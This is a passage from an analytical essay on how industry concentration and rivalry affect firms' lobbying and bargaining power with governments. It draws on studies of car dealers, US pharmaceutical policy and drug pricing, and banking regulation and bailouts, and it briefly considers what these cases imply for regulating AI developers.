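Free riding seems to explain the increase better than the mechanism in the merger model by Cowgill and colleagues, in which rivals compete away the gains from protection. A merged group receives a larger share of the benefit when its state passes a favourable law, so it has less reason to free ride. If rivalry were the main reason, lobbying should have risen most after mergers that greatly increased the buyer's share of a local market, but it did not.

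Dealers already shared costs through state associations, which did about 90 percent of the industry's lobbying. Where membership figures were available, more than 80 percent of dealers belonged. ITIF correctly cites car dealers as proof that small firms can become powerful by joining forces. But the associations evidently had not solved the free-riding problem, since their revenue rose by about $120,000 a year after a merger, probably in part from voluntary contributions by the merged groups.

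Other dealers responded by lobbying less. In states whose markets do not cross state lines, regional associations and individual dealers outside the merger became about 17 percentage points less likely to lobby. The industry's total lobbying spending still rose because these groups had never spent much.

### Comparing concentrated and competitive industries

Some researchers have studied mergers to see what happens when concentration changes, and others have compared lobbying in concentrated and competitive industries. *Competition and Political Organization* (2012), by Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi, found that firms in concentrated industries more often lobby alone on trade policy. This tendency was stronger where firms' products differed from their rivals'.

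This makes company budgets a misleading measure. If two firms leave an association and spend the same money on their own lobbyists, company lobbying rises but the industry's total stays the same. The association results in the merger study matter because they suggest that the increase was not merely a switch from joint to individual lobbying.

McCarty and Shahshahani looked for a broader relationship between economic and political concentration by calculating the concentration index for lobbying as well as for sales. They found no sign that sectors with concentrated sales had more concentrated lobbying, and if anything the relationship was negative. In an average year, only about 39 of the 100 companies with the highest revenue were also among the 100 that spent the most on lobbying. Apple, for instance, often had the highest revenue of the six technology companies they examined, but since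 2012 it had spent less on lobbying than any of the others except Twitter.

Their main test measures how lobbying is distributed among companies, so it could miss a change in the total amount. If every company in an industry doubled its lobbying budget, the concentration of lobbying would stay the same. They tested the amount separately and again found no relationship between a sector's concentration and the share of its revenue spent on lobbying.

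McCarty and Shahshahani's test is less decisive than it sounds. They used very broad sectors, such as "information", which combines film studios with telephone companies and software firms. For lack of data, they left out 8 of 20 sectors, including manufacturing, which lobbied more than any other. The concentration figures come from a census held every five years, so their 211 observations contain only about 34 separate measurements of concentration. Even their most precise estimate is consistent with a sector spending about 50% more on lobbying if its concentration index is 100 points higher, though they describe the result as a precise zero.

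They also compared individual firms. When a company's revenue grew by 1 percent, its lobbying spending grew by about 0.7 percent, and the four largest firms in a sector hardly differed from the rest. At that rate, a company that doubled its revenue would spend 62 percent more on lobbying, so two equal companies that merged would spend 19 percent less than they had separately. Cowgill and colleagues, however, found that merged firms spent more.

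The two results can both be right, because a merger removes a rival, while a company can grow by winning customers and still have the same number of rivals. Cowgill and colleagues held the merging firms' combined revenue constant to isolate the effect of losing a rival, while the estimate by McCarty and Shahshahani combines growth of every kind.

Comparisons between industries can also hide the effect of past victories, because an industry that won its protection decades ago may need only a small budget to defend it. McCarty and Shahshahani suggest something similar for agriculture, where an average of only 55 organisations lobbied each year, compared with 427 in a typical sector. Farmers are known for their political influence, but they may spend little because few organisations oppose them.

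The relationship between an industry's concentration and its political contributions may not be linear. Kevin Grier, Michael Munger and Brian Roberts found in *The Determinants of Industry Political Activity, 1978–1986* (1994) that PAC contributions rose with concentration up to a point and then fell. A study that fits a straight line to such a pattern could find no relationship.

Adding together two kinds of lobbying from the formal models can produce a peak like this. Suppose firms lobby for protection, as in the merger model, and also fight over a prize worth 0.4 in the same units. Five firms would spend 0.07 on protection and 0.32 on the fight, or 0.39 in total. Two firms would spend 0.32 and 0.20, or 0.52. A monopoly would spend 0.50, all of it on protection, because it has no rival to fight. The peak depends on the size of the prize, and with a much smaller one the monopoly would spend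 the most. To know which case they were looking at, researchers would need to separate spending on shared-interest rules from spending on divisive ones, and federal spending reports do not allow this.

### From spending to enacted bills

Companies that lobby more after a merger do not necessarily get better terms from the government. Researchers can rarely check this, but they can for car dealers, because six of the states in Moshary and Slattery's study require lobbyists to report which bills they support or oppose.

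After a large merger, bills that car dealers supported were 7.2 percentage points more likely to become law, compared with a previous passage rate of about 43 percent. This increase appeared only in states whose car markets lay mostly within their borders, where lobbying also grew most. Dealers did not lobby on more bills, so they apparently put more effort into each one.

Moshary and Slattery estimate that a 10 percent increase in lobbying raised the rate of enactment by 2 to 3 percent. They note that an earlier study of universities seeking federal grants found a similar response. They value an enacted bill at $5.4 million to the industry, based on dealers' willingness to pay for lobbying. Dealers in a typical state supported about seven bills a year, so the higher success rate would be worth about $2.8 million, or $20 for each car sold. That calculation assumes dealers choose their lobbying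 budgets to maximise profit.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring bargaining power, and it suggests that consolidation weakened legislators' position as well as raising spending. But the evidence comes from only six states, and only Massachusetts had a merger in a border market. The success rate would also rise if dealers began supporting bills that were more likely to pass anyway. And counting enacted bills misses any concessions legislators obtained from the dealers before passing them.

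## Case histories from pharmaceuticals

Studying individual negotiations can show what each side gave up. In four episodes from the US drug industry, at least some of the terms are public. These episodes are better evidence on bargaining power than on lobbying spending.

### A trade between two kinds of drug maker

Brand-name companies develop and patent new drugs, and generic companies sell copies once the patents expire. No one can sell a drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and since 1962 the law has required proof that a new drug works. For drugs approved after that year, the FDA made generic companies repeat the clinical trials, which few could afford. Hemphill and Sampat (2025), in *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals*, cite reports that more than 100 of these drugs had no generic rival after their patents expired.

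Brand-name companies complained that trials and FDA review used up much of a patent's 17-year term. In 1981 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to extend their patents. The House took it up in September 1982 under a fast procedure that required a two-thirds majority, and Henry Waxman, a Democrat who wanted cheaper generics, gathered enough votes to block it. It failed by two votes, according to Brookings' *Hatch-Waxman at 40* (2024), the transcript of a panel of people who worked on the eventual law. If the bill had passed, the panelists thought, the industry would have had no reason to do anything but fight Waxman on generics.

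After that vote, brand-name companies could no longer expect longer patents without giving something in return. Having no deal still suited companies with old best-sellers that faced no generic competition, but it was worse for those whose newest drugs had little patent life left. Waxman put both measures in one bill and looked for allies in the second group.

Waxman found Pfizer, whose popular arthritis drug Feldene was about to lose its patent. He added ten years' protection from generics for new drugs approved between 1982 and the law's enactment, a group that included Feldene. William Schultz, then a consumer lobbyist, recalled at the Brookings event that his side was shocked and asked Waxman why he had done it, and that Waxman answered that he wanted a bill. The clause worked much like the sweetener in a divide-and-conquer offer, although Pfizer was also among the companies with the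 most to gain from the overall deal.

Ten other companies, including Merck, Johnson & Johnson and Roche, still objected to the bill in June 1984, although the industry's trade association backed it. The companies' joint statement, American Home Products (1984), put their share of private US drug research at about half. They wanted the bill to extend more kinds of patent, and they opposed letting generic companies test copies before a patent expired.

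Senator Orrin Hatch, a Republican and the industry's main ally, finally told the holdouts to agree to a deal or he would leave them to deal with Waxman and the generic companies on their own. He also improved their terms. The table compares the House bill, as described in the House Judiciary Committee's *Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984* (1984), with the compromise Hatch presented in the Congressional Record's *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act Amendment* (1984).

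| Term | House bill | Senate compromise, August 1984 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest wait for a generic during a patent dispute | 18 months | 30 months |
| Minimum protection for new drugs, regardless of patents | 4 years, for unpatentable substances only | 5 years, for any new active ingredient |
| Patent a company could extend | The first one only | Any one |
| Limit on the extension | 5 years, and 14 years on the market in total | The same |

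Almost all the dissenters then supported the bill. The panel's account of an ultimatum is incomplete, because holding out had won better terms for every brand-name company, including those that had agreed earlier. The holdouts probably benefited from the timing, because the session was ending and a single senator could block the bill.

The split also gave Congress better information. The brand-name companies had relied on a study that put a drug's effective patent life at 7.5 years. Generics' *New Drug Law* (1985), an article in a generic industry magazine, reports that brand-name companies had paid for the study and that their lawyer refused to hand over the raw data. When a later sponsor of the patent bill insisted on seeing the data, Congress's analysis found an effective patent life of nearly 15 years for the most prescribed drugs. Both figures could be right if best-sellers reached the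 market faster than other drugs. Still, the episode is close to what Milgrom and Roberts predicted for companies whose evidence officials can demand and check.

Generics filled 19 percent of US prescriptions before the Hatch-Waxman Act and nearly 90 percent by 2018, according to *What is Hatch-Waxman* (2018). A generic company that overturned a weak patent would have opened the market to free-riding rivals, so the law gave the first challenger 180 days as the only new generic seller. Brand-name companies responded by patenting more. Hemphill and Sampat found that the median new drug went from one listed patent in the mid-1980s to seven in 2012–2014. Yet Sampat told the Brookings audience that the time before the first generic arrived had stayed at 11 to 13 years, because challengers usually defeated the weaker patents.

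The generic companies also kept lobbying. Downey (1999) told senators on the industry's behalf that another patent-extension bill, prompted by the allergy drug Claritin, would cost patients billions of dollars. Brand-name companies have faced a well-informed opponent on patent extensions ever since.

### The power to withhold approval

Congress had to assemble a majority to get anything in the 1984 negotiations, whereas the FDA can simply withhold approval, and companies accept costly tests to get it. The ten dissenting companies said that testing a drug took about two years and $6 million in 1962, and seven to ten years and $70–85 million by 1984. They asked for longer patents to compensate, but they did not ask Congress to drop the tests. They also argued that the generics bill would weaken the FDA's authority over safety.

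The political scientist Daniel Carpenter thinks legal authority alone cannot explain the FDA's power. His *Reputation and Power* (2010) treats the agency's reputation as the main source of that power and also as a limit on it. He told the Harvard Gazette ("Peering into gearworks of FDA," 2010) that people believe the FDA has kept them safe and generally gets its decisions right. A company that attacks an agency with that reputation risks making its own drug look dangerous.

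The same reputation can make officials too cautious. Approving a harmful drug may cause a scandal, but few people notice the patients whom a delayed drug would have helped. *Drug Kingpin*, a hostile review of Carpenter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, makes this objection and argues that regulators gain esteem by saying no. The FDA's strong position therefore does not prove that its terms are best for patients.

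By the early 1990s the FDA had long backlogs and too few reviewers. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let it charge companies for reviews, and in return the agency accepted performance goals, including deadlines. American Action Forum's *Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement* explains that every five years the FDA discusses new goals with industry and sets them out in a "commitment letter". Congress must also renew the law every five years. Fees covered about 65 percent of the FDA's spending on prescription drugs in 2011, according to Center Forward's *FDA User Fees* (2012).

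A company pays the application fee whatever the FDA decides, so the fee does not buy approval of a particular drug. The industry might gain leverage when the law authorizing the fees comes up for renewal. The current law expires in September 2027, and if it lapses, the FDA can no longer collect the fees. BIO (2026), the biotechnology companies' trade association, recalls that the agency prepared layoff notices for thousands of reviewers as past deadlines approached.

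Without a deal, companies would suffer too, since losing reviewers would delay their drugs. This shared risk limits how far either side can push the other. But companies all want faster reviews and negotiate together, so the FDA cannot play one off against another as Waxman did. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* reports that the FDA has hired more reviewers and become faster, and that worries about conflicts of interest return at each renewal. Faster reviews alone do not show that industry obtained weaker standards, because extra staff would speed up reviews anyway.

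### Prices before and after a rival arrives

Price negotiations are a more direct test of whether rivals improve a government's terms. In late 2013 Gilead Sciences launched Sovaldi, a hepatitis C drug, at $1,000 a pill. The FDA approved a rival treatment from AbbVie on 19 December 2014. Three days later Express Scripts, the largest US manager of drug benefits for insurers and employers, announced a deal with AbbVie. The deal made AbbVie's product the exclusive hepatitis C treatment for millions of patients in exchange for a discount, according to Xconomy's *Gilead Exec* (2015). Gilead quickly made deals with other large buyers.

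Gilead's average discount on its hepatitis C drugs was 22 percent at the end of 2014, and the company expected it to reach 46 percent in 2015. Fortune's *Bigger drug discounts put question mark over Gilead's stellar run* (2015) reports that many analysts had assumed 25 to 30 percent. Gilead would keep 54 cents of each dollar of list price instead of 78, or 31 percent less.

List prices hardly moved, and they did not show the main effect of AbbVie's arrival. AbbVie charged $83,319 for a course of treatment, while Gilead's newer drug, Harvoni, cost up to $94,500. Merck entered in 2016 with a list price about 35 percent below its rivals', according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2016).

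Government buyers also benefited, though not equally. The head of the state Medicaid directors' association told Medical Xpress (2015) that AbbVie's drug had helped states win bigger rebates for Medicaid, the joint federal and state insurance for people with low incomes. The law forbade Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for people over 65, from negotiating prices. The law also entitled Medicaid to large discounts, so some of the increase in Gilead's average discount might reflect more sales to Medicaid patients. Competition is still the most likely main cause, because the Express Scripts deal happened so quickly.

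A broader comparison found a similar pattern. Beinfeld, LaMountain and colleagues (2025) studied 161 expensive specialty drugs in *What drug characteristics explain the wide range of manufacturer rebates?* After adjusting for other differences, they found that rebates were about 14 percentage points larger for drugs with four or more alternatives than for drugs with none. With one to three alternatives, the difference was 7 points and could have been due to chance. Rebates for cancer drugs were about 12 points smaller. Medicare's private drug plans must cover cancer drugs, so a plan cannot threaten to drop one, and the existence of alternatives gives it little bargaining power.

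The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 let Medicare negotiate prices for some costly drugs that have no generic equivalent. A company that refuses must pay a heavy tax on the drug's sales or withdraw all its products from Medicare and Medicaid, so its outside option is very poor. Pink Sheet's *Medicare Price Negotiations* reports that the government starts from the prices and benefits of competing treatments when it sets its first offer.

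In the third round, which ended in November 2026, the government raised all its offers during the talks and the companies lowered all of theirs. They agreed on nine drugs this way, and for five of them the government accepted the company's latest counteroffer. The makers of the other four drugs accepted a written final offer. The table gives the results from *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Program*, published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

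| Main use | Cut from Medicare's 2025 gross cost |
| --- | --- |
| Type 2 diabetes | Trulicity 84%, Tradjenta 83% |
| Chronic lung disease | Anoro Ellipta 72% |
| Arthritis, psoriasis and bowel disease | Cosentyx 67%, Orencia 57%, Cimzia 37%, Entyvio 34% |
| Cancer | Erleada 51%, Lenvima 46%, Verzenio 44%, Kisqali 43% |
| Depression and schizophrenia | Rexulti 41% |
| HIV | Biktarvy 37% |

Drugs with close substitutes seemed to fare worse, though not in every case. Diabetes drugs have many rivals and took the largest cuts. The breast cancer drugs Verzenio and Kisqali, which compete with each other, ended up at the same price, $8,650 a month. But Cimzia's price fell by only 37 percent, even though other drugs on the list treat every condition it is used for.

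The bigger problem is that gross cost ignores the rebates companies were already paying, which are usually larger where there is more competition. If a diabetes drug lists at $100 and its maker already returns $70, an 84 percent cut in the list price lowers the real price from $30 to $16, or by 47 percent. If the maker already returned $80, the real price falls from $20 to $16, or by only 20 percent. For a cancer drug with the same list price, a $15 rebate and a 46 percent cut, the real price falls from $85 to $54, or by 36 percent. The cancer drug's real cut could therefore be smaller or larger than the diabetes drug's, depending on the diabetes rebate. The published figures are consistent with competition lowering the final price, but they do not show that Medicare's new powers achieved the most where drugs had close substitutes.

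The agency estimates that the new prices would have lowered Medicare's net spending on the 13 drugs in 2025 by 45 percent, or by 33 percent after counting discounts companies already had to give under another program. Other governments seem to do better. For five cancer drugs from earlier rounds, *Implications of Medicare Negotiation and Most-Favored-Nation Pricing for Cancer Medicine Costs* reports negotiated discounts of 38 to 60 percent from list prices. Matching the average price in other rich countries would have meant discounts of 63 to 85 percent.

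### Separate deals under a tariff threat

The Trump administration tried to get those foreign prices through individual agreements. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to seek "most-favoured-nation" prices, in line with what comparable countries pay. If companies did not offer them, the health secretary was to propose rules imposing them, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Announces Actions to Put American Patients First* (2025). The administration approached 17 large companies before any others, and it also threatened tariffs on imported drugs.

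| Date | Companies signing |
| --- | --- |
| 30 September 2025 | Pfizer |
| October and November 2025 | AstraZeneca, EMD Serono, Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk |
| 19 December 2025 | Amgen, Boehringer Ingelheim, Bristol Myers Squibb, Genentech, Gilead, GSK, Merck, Novartis, Sanofi |
| Later | AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Regeneron |
| 31 August 2026 | Nine mid-sized companies |

Pfizer received a three-year exemption from the tariffs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, called the tariff threat a "powerful tool". The nine companies that signed deals in December also received three years' relief, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Trump inks drug pricing, tariff deals with nine biopharma companies* (2025).

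An April 2026 order made the cost of refusing a pricing deal more specific. Sentinel Colorado reports that companies that had signed a deal and were building US plants would pay no tariff on patented drugs. Those building plants without a deal would pay 20 percent, rising to 100 percent after four years, and others could face 100 percent. Large companies had 120 days to negotiate, and smaller ones had 180. The nine mid-sized companies signed about a month before the 180-day deadline.

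PhRMA, the brand-name companies' trade association, had publicly opposed most-favoured-nation pricing, but it was not a party to the agreements. There is little public evidence on whether it tried to persuade its members to refuse together. That would have been difficult, because a company that refused could face a tariff that its competitors were exempt from.

The known terms do not show that early signers got better deals, although the order of signing resembles a divide-and-conquer campaign. The December deals followed a similar pattern to the first five. Merck, Bristol Myers Squibb and GSK also promised ingredients for a national stockpile, according to Transport Topics' *9 Drugmakers Reach Deals With Trump on Prices to Avoid Tariffs*, so some later signers may have conceded slightly more. Each company had reason to fear a tariff regardless of what the others did, which could explain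 the signatures without a strategic sequence of offers.

In return, companies agreed to most-favoured-nation prices in Medicaid, discounts for patients who buy directly, commitments on the prices of new drugs, and US investment. Vogel, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Medicare spending and most-favored-nation pricing models*, point out that the deals may have weakened the government's fallback option, two compulsory trials of international pricing in Medicare that it proposed in December 2025. At least ten signers have said their agreements exempt them from Medicare pricing trials. The 26 signers made drugs accounting for 92 percent of eligible spending on medicines given by doctors and 74 percent of eligible spending on pharmacy drugs. If all of them are exempt, the administration gave up much of its fallback option to get the voluntary deals. The loss is smaller than those percentages suggest,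 because each trial would cover only a quarter of patients and the government may never finalise them.

President Trump said in August 2026 that the agreements would save Americans more than $600 billion (Deseret News, 2026). An earlier official projection exceeded $500 billion over ten years, but *The Shaky Assumptions Behind Trump's Over $500 Billion in Projected Drug Savings* (Yandell, 2026) found that it assumed much broader policies than those in force. Drug prices fell in 2026, but experts interviewed for *Trump Claims Credit for Drug Price Decline. Experts Say It's More Complicated* (Cuno-Booth, 2026) doubted that the agreements contributed much to the decline.

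Medicaid already received large discounts, which left less room for new savings. In mid-September, NPR's *A year ago, President Trump pledged to lower Medicaid drug prices* (2026) still could not establish which Medicaid drugs the deals affected, and each state had to opt in. A day later, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Announces Lower Drug Prices* (2026) announced lower prices for all 50 states' programs. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) then obtained the Pfizer and Lilly agreements under the Freedom of Information Act and concluded that they favoured the companies over patients. The administration clearly had enough leverage to get 26 signatures, but by late 2026 there was no reliable estimate of how much the deals had actually saved.

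### From buying drugs to regulating AI

A buyer that needs only one good offer, as Express Scripts did, can reject the more expensive of two good products. But a safety regulator usually needs every seller to comply, because one company's safe product does not make another company's product safe.

Rival drug makers can still help a safety regulator. Patients lose less from the refusal of a dangerous drug when another treatment is available, and one company's compliance is evidence that others could comply too. The hepatitis C case is therefore a reasonable guide to how substitutes strengthen a government willing to say no. The tariff deals are a weaker guide because a safety agency rarely controls trade policy.

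AI developers in the United States and the European Union generally do not need government approval before they sell a model. Delay therefore costs them much less than it costs a drug company, and officials have to act to stop a sale instead of withholding permission. Governments also pay for a large share of medicines but are only one of many customers for AI, so refusing to buy is a smaller threat.

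AI also has no equivalent of patent expiry, which regularly gives generic companies new products to copy and a reason to lobby against longer protection. Developers of open-weight models may oppose rules that favour the leading closed developers, but they can release competing models without waiting for a patent to expire. They might also join the closed developers in opposing a costly safety test, whereas generic companies did not share brand-name companies' interest in longer patents.

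## Case histories from banking

For much of the twentieth century, US banks fought one another over whether a bank could open branches across its home state, and legislators could find allies inside the industry. Since 2023, banks have mostly united against higher capital requirements, and regulators have found almost no allies among them.

### Small banks against large ones

Until the 1970s most states restricted bank branches, and some banned them altogether. States first adopted these limits partly to raise money. In the nineteenth century they charged for bank charters and often owned shares in the banks, so they profited from shielding local banks from competition. Later the main beneficiaries were small banks, which had higher costs and would have lost customers to larger ones.

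Kroszner and Strahan (1999), in *What Drives Deregulation?*, studied when each state first let banks convert acquired banks into branches. Of 39 states that still prohibited this in 1970, 36 had allowed it by 1992, after an average wait of 15.8 years. The paper uses a hazard model, which estimates how likely a state is to deregulate in a given year if it has not yet done so. The table gives the estimated effect of raising each factor by one standard deviation, a typical difference between observations.

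| Factor | Effect on the wait |
| --- | --- |
| Small banks' share of the state's banking assets | 4.7 years longer |
| Small banks' capital, relative to large banks' | 2.4 years longer |
| Size of the insurance industry, where banks could sell insurance | 3.5 years longer |
| Share of businesses with fewer than 20 employees | About 3 years shorter |
| Democratic control of state government | About 2 years longer |

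States with the most assets in small, costly banks deregulated later, even though they had the most to gain. If states had deregulated mainly to help the public, these states should have moved first. Reform also came later where insurers, who had reason to fear competition from bank branches, were strong. That estimate loses its statistical significance once Kroszner and Strahan allow for differences between regions, but the estimate for small banks remains significant. Small businesses borrow heavily from banks and gain from competition between them, so their effect on the timing of reform could reflect either lobbying or concern for the public.

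The same forces seem to have operated in Congress. In November 1991 the House voted 210 to 208 for an amendment to allow interstate branching, though the bill containing it later failed. A one-standard-deviation increase in small banks' share of a state's assets made its representatives about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the amendment.

Kroszner and Strahan inferred each group's strength from its size and finances and did not measure lobbying directly. Their results therefore concern the rules that governments adopted, not whether small banks spent more on lobbying where they resisted longer.

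Division within the industry was not enough to bring reform either, since large and small banks had disagreed for decades before the limits began to fall. Kroszner and Strahan point to technology, because cash machines, banking by post and telephone, and statistical credit scoring let distant banks compete for small banks' customers. This made local monopolies less valuable, so their owners had less reason to defend them. *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation*, published by the Cato Institute, reports that after the limits were lifted, loan losses and operating costs fell sharply and banks passed most of the savings on to borrowers through lower loan rates.

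### Banks that can choose their regulator

A US bank can get its charter, or licence to operate, from a state or the federal government. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with a national charter. A state-chartered bank has both a state and a federal supervisor, who usually take turns examining it.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare supervisors. Both supervisors judge the same bank, on a schedule that neither the bank nor the examiners choose, which avoids the problem that an agency may give more bad ratings simply because it has worse banks. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the main sample was state banks with assets below $10 billion from 1996 to 2010. Examiners rate each bank from 1, the best, to 5, and a poor rating brings closer supervision and higher deposit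 insurance premiums.

Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported more bad loans and higher capital ratios under federal supervision. Banks whose state supervisors were lenient relative to the federal ones were more likely to get into severe trouble later, which is some evidence that the stricter ratings were also more accurate.

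Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the suspicion that state examiners hoped for jobs at the banks. They attribute the gap to differences in staff, money and how much supervisors care about the local economy. A supervisor who worries about local lending may go easy on a bank even if it has never asked for a favour, which broadly fits Lindblom's account of structural power.

A national bank that takes a state charter therefore exchanges some federal examinations for ones that are probably more lenient. How much it gains is uncertain, because the study did not cover the OCC. It usually saves on fees as well, since the OCC charges banks for supervision and the federal agencies that examine state banks mostly do not. In December 2026 the OCC cut its fees for 2027 by 25 percent, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026). The cut makes switching to a state charter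 less attractive, whatever the OCC's reason for it.

More direct evidence that switching charters benefits banks comes from *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014), which found that banks received better ratings after switching but failed more often than other banks with the same rating. This suggests that the new supervisors rated them generously and that the banks had not become safer.

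In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched its regulator to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that depended on fees from the firms it supervised. Another of those firms, Washington Mutual, supplied more than a tenth of the agency's income before collapsing in 2008. In 2010 Congress voted to abolish the agency and made it harder for banks under serious enforcement orders to change charters. Countrywide's move was an unusual form of exit because the company did not relocate, and only its former regulator lost anything.

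### Lenders that lobbied before the crash

Deniz Igan, Prachi Mishra and Thierry Tressel (2012), in *A Fistful of Dollars*, matched US lenders' lobbying reports with their mortgages from 2000 to 2007. Lenders that lobbied more on mortgage lending and securitisation (packaging loans and selling them to investors) made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes. Their lending and the proportion of loans they sold on also grew faster. More borrowers later fell behind on payments in the areas where these lenders had expanded most quickly.

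The lobbying lenders' shares did unusually badly when Lehman Brothers collapsed and unusually well when the government announced its bailout. They were also more likely to receive bailout money.

These lenders may have lobbied to keep risky lending legal, expecting the government to rescue them if it went wrong. But lenders that already specialised in risky mortgages would have had more reason to lobby against a stricter law, even if their lobbying achieved nothing. Their losses on those mortgages could also explain why they needed bailouts. The study is good evidence that lobbying and risky lending went together, but much weaker evidence that lobbying secured the lax rules or the bailouts.

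### The rescues of 2008

A bank's capital is, roughly, the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. In October 2008 the US and British governments wanted to put public capital into all their large banks, including the healthy ones, because if only weak banks took the money, everyone would know which banks to avoid.

On 13 October 2008 the US Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, called in the heads of nine banks and told them to take $125 billion between them. Wells Fargo objected that it did not need the money. Paulson's notes for the meeting included a warning that regulators would require any bank that refused the money to take it anyway. All nine signed that day.

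Britain had announced its own plan five days earlier. HSBC declined public money and moved £750 million from elsewhere in the group into its British bank. Barclays raised capital from investors in Qatar and Abu Dhabi. The government initially committed £37 billion to Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), Lloyds TSB and HBOS, all of which were in difficulty or about to merge with a bank that was.

Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke (2014), in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States*, attribute the difference between the two countries' bailouts to where the banks expected to earn their money. The large American banks depended on the US market and could not risk defying its regulators. HSBC earned most of its revenue outside Britain, so it depended less on British regulators.

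Suppose two banks each earn 10 a year, joining a rescue costs each of them 1, and an angry regulator could take away a fifth of what a bank earns at home. The bank that earns 9 at home joins because refusing could lose it 1.8, while the bank that earns 2 at home refuses because it risks only 0.4. Neither has lobbied, and the second doesn't need to threaten to leave.

Both governments had poor outside options, because letting several large banks fail could have stopped payments and lending across the economy. Weak banks therefore had leverage, since the government had to save them on some terms. Healthy banks had less leverage. A rescue could go ahead without HSBC, for example, though the banks that took part would look worse.

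Barclays fits this explanation poorly because it had a larger British business relative to its size than HSBC did, yet it also stayed out of the rescue. Access to private money may therefore have mattered as much as foreign revenue. The British plan required banks to reach a certain level of capital but let them choose where to get it. HSBC and Barclays defeated the plan for a common public rescue, but they still had to meet the capital requirement.

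The terms of the US plan also make American leverage look less impressive. The government could make healthy banks take part, but it did not drive a hard bargain with the banks that needed help. Its preferred shares paid it 5 percent a year for the first five years, while the British government's paid 12 percent. Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales (2010), in *Paulson's Gift*, estimated that the US plan, which included guarantees for bank debt, raised the value of the largest banks' shares and debt by about $130 billion at a cost to taxpayers of $21–44 billion.

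However, a rescue that includes healthy banks is less risky for taxpayers. The US Treasury eventually made a profit on its bank capital programme, whereas Britain had lost about £10 billion on RBS by the time it sold its last shares in 2025. Much of that difference reflects how weak RBS was, which better bargaining could not have fixed.

Woll (2016) compares more countries and interprets the bank rescues differently. She argues that differences in lobbying cannot explain why some rescues cost the public more than others, and that banks did best where they stayed disorganised and left the government to stabilise the economy. Each bank would benefit from a rescue fund whether or not it contributed, so a government that could not get the banks to act together had to fund the rescue.

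If Woll is right, the claim that policymakers get better terms from divided firms needs qualifying. Free riding hurts an industry when its firms have to organise a joint refusal, but it can help the industry when the government wants a joint contribution. Culpepper and Reinke's explanation is compatible with Woll's, since American officials overcame collective inaction by threatening each bank separately.

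### The united campaign against higher capital

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in many countries agreed to make banks hold more capital, under a series of standards called Basel III. In July 2023, four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies proposed rules to implement the last part of Basel III. Banks ran an unusually public campaign against the proposal. Their trade associations bought television advertisements, including during football games, arguing that the rules would make mortgages and business loans more expensive. They also hired lawyers to prepare for a possible lawsuit.

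Banking Dive reports the increases under the first two plans. ABA Banking Journal (2026), which the bankers' association publishes, reports the Fed staff's estimate for the third.

| Date | Plan | Change in capital requirements for the largest banks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | Formal proposal | +19% |
| September 2024 | Revision outlined by Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision | +9% |
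| March 2026 | New proposals under his successor, Michelle Bowman | −4.8% |

A bank that had to hold $100 of capital before would have needed $119 under the first plan, $109 under the second and about $95 under the third. The requirement fell by $10 between the first and second plans and by $14 between the second and third. These amounts are approximate because the groups of banks differ slightly, but they help separate the possible causes.

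The change of government cannot directly explain the first $10, because Barr and the Biden administration were in office throughout. Lobbying and the threat of a lawsuit are both obvious possible explanations. The threat improved the banks' outside option, since a court might have thrown out the whole rule. Regulators may also have wanted a compromise that would survive if the November 2024 election went against them. The election did go against them, and the agencies never formally issued the revision.

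Some of the objections were also technical, and some were probably right. Critics argued that both the 2023 plan and the Fed's annual stress tests would require capital against the same losses. In her March 2026 speech *Capital Rules for the Real Economy*, Bowman (2026) presented her approach as a way to remove such overlaps and match requirements to actual risk. Even Barr, who dissented from the 2026 proposals, said in his *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026) that they contained many provisions he had supported since 2023 or 2024.

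But lobbyists also make technical arguments, and a regulator who corrects a real mistake after a bank points it out has learned from lobbying without giving way to it. To tell learning from giving way, someone would have to check each provision of the rule to see whether the agencies changed only what critics had shown to be wrong.

The change of government matters much more for the last $14. President Trump took office in January 2025, Barr gave up the supervision post, and Bowman, who had voted against the 2023 proposal, took it over. A board with different views could have reversed the plan without any lobbying. Still, the Fed voted 6–1 to seek comment on the new proposals, and Jerome Powell, who had supported issuing the 2023 plan, was in the majority, though a vote to seek comment commits him to less than a vote for a final rule.

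Some large banks had wanted branching reform, but none had an interest in supporting the original proposal, so regulators had no comparable allies. Small banks might have objected to relief for their biggest rivals. Barr, dissenting from an earlier cut in capital requirements, noted comments that the cut would favour the largest banks over community and regional ones (Federal Reserve, 2025). The March 2026 package gave small banks less reason to object because it would cut requirements by 7.8 percent for smaller banks, more than for the largest. Whether or not the agencies intended this, it made a split in the industry less likely.

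Culpepper's theory that business does best when voters are not watching fits this case badly, because the banks paid to publicize the dispute. They could do so because they had a simple argument about the cost of loans, while the benefit of more capital is protection against a crisis that may never come.

Britain and the European Union added to the pressure by postponing parts of their own Basel rules while they waited to see what the United States would do. Barr warned that a much weaker American version could set off a "race to the bottom", Banking Dive reports.

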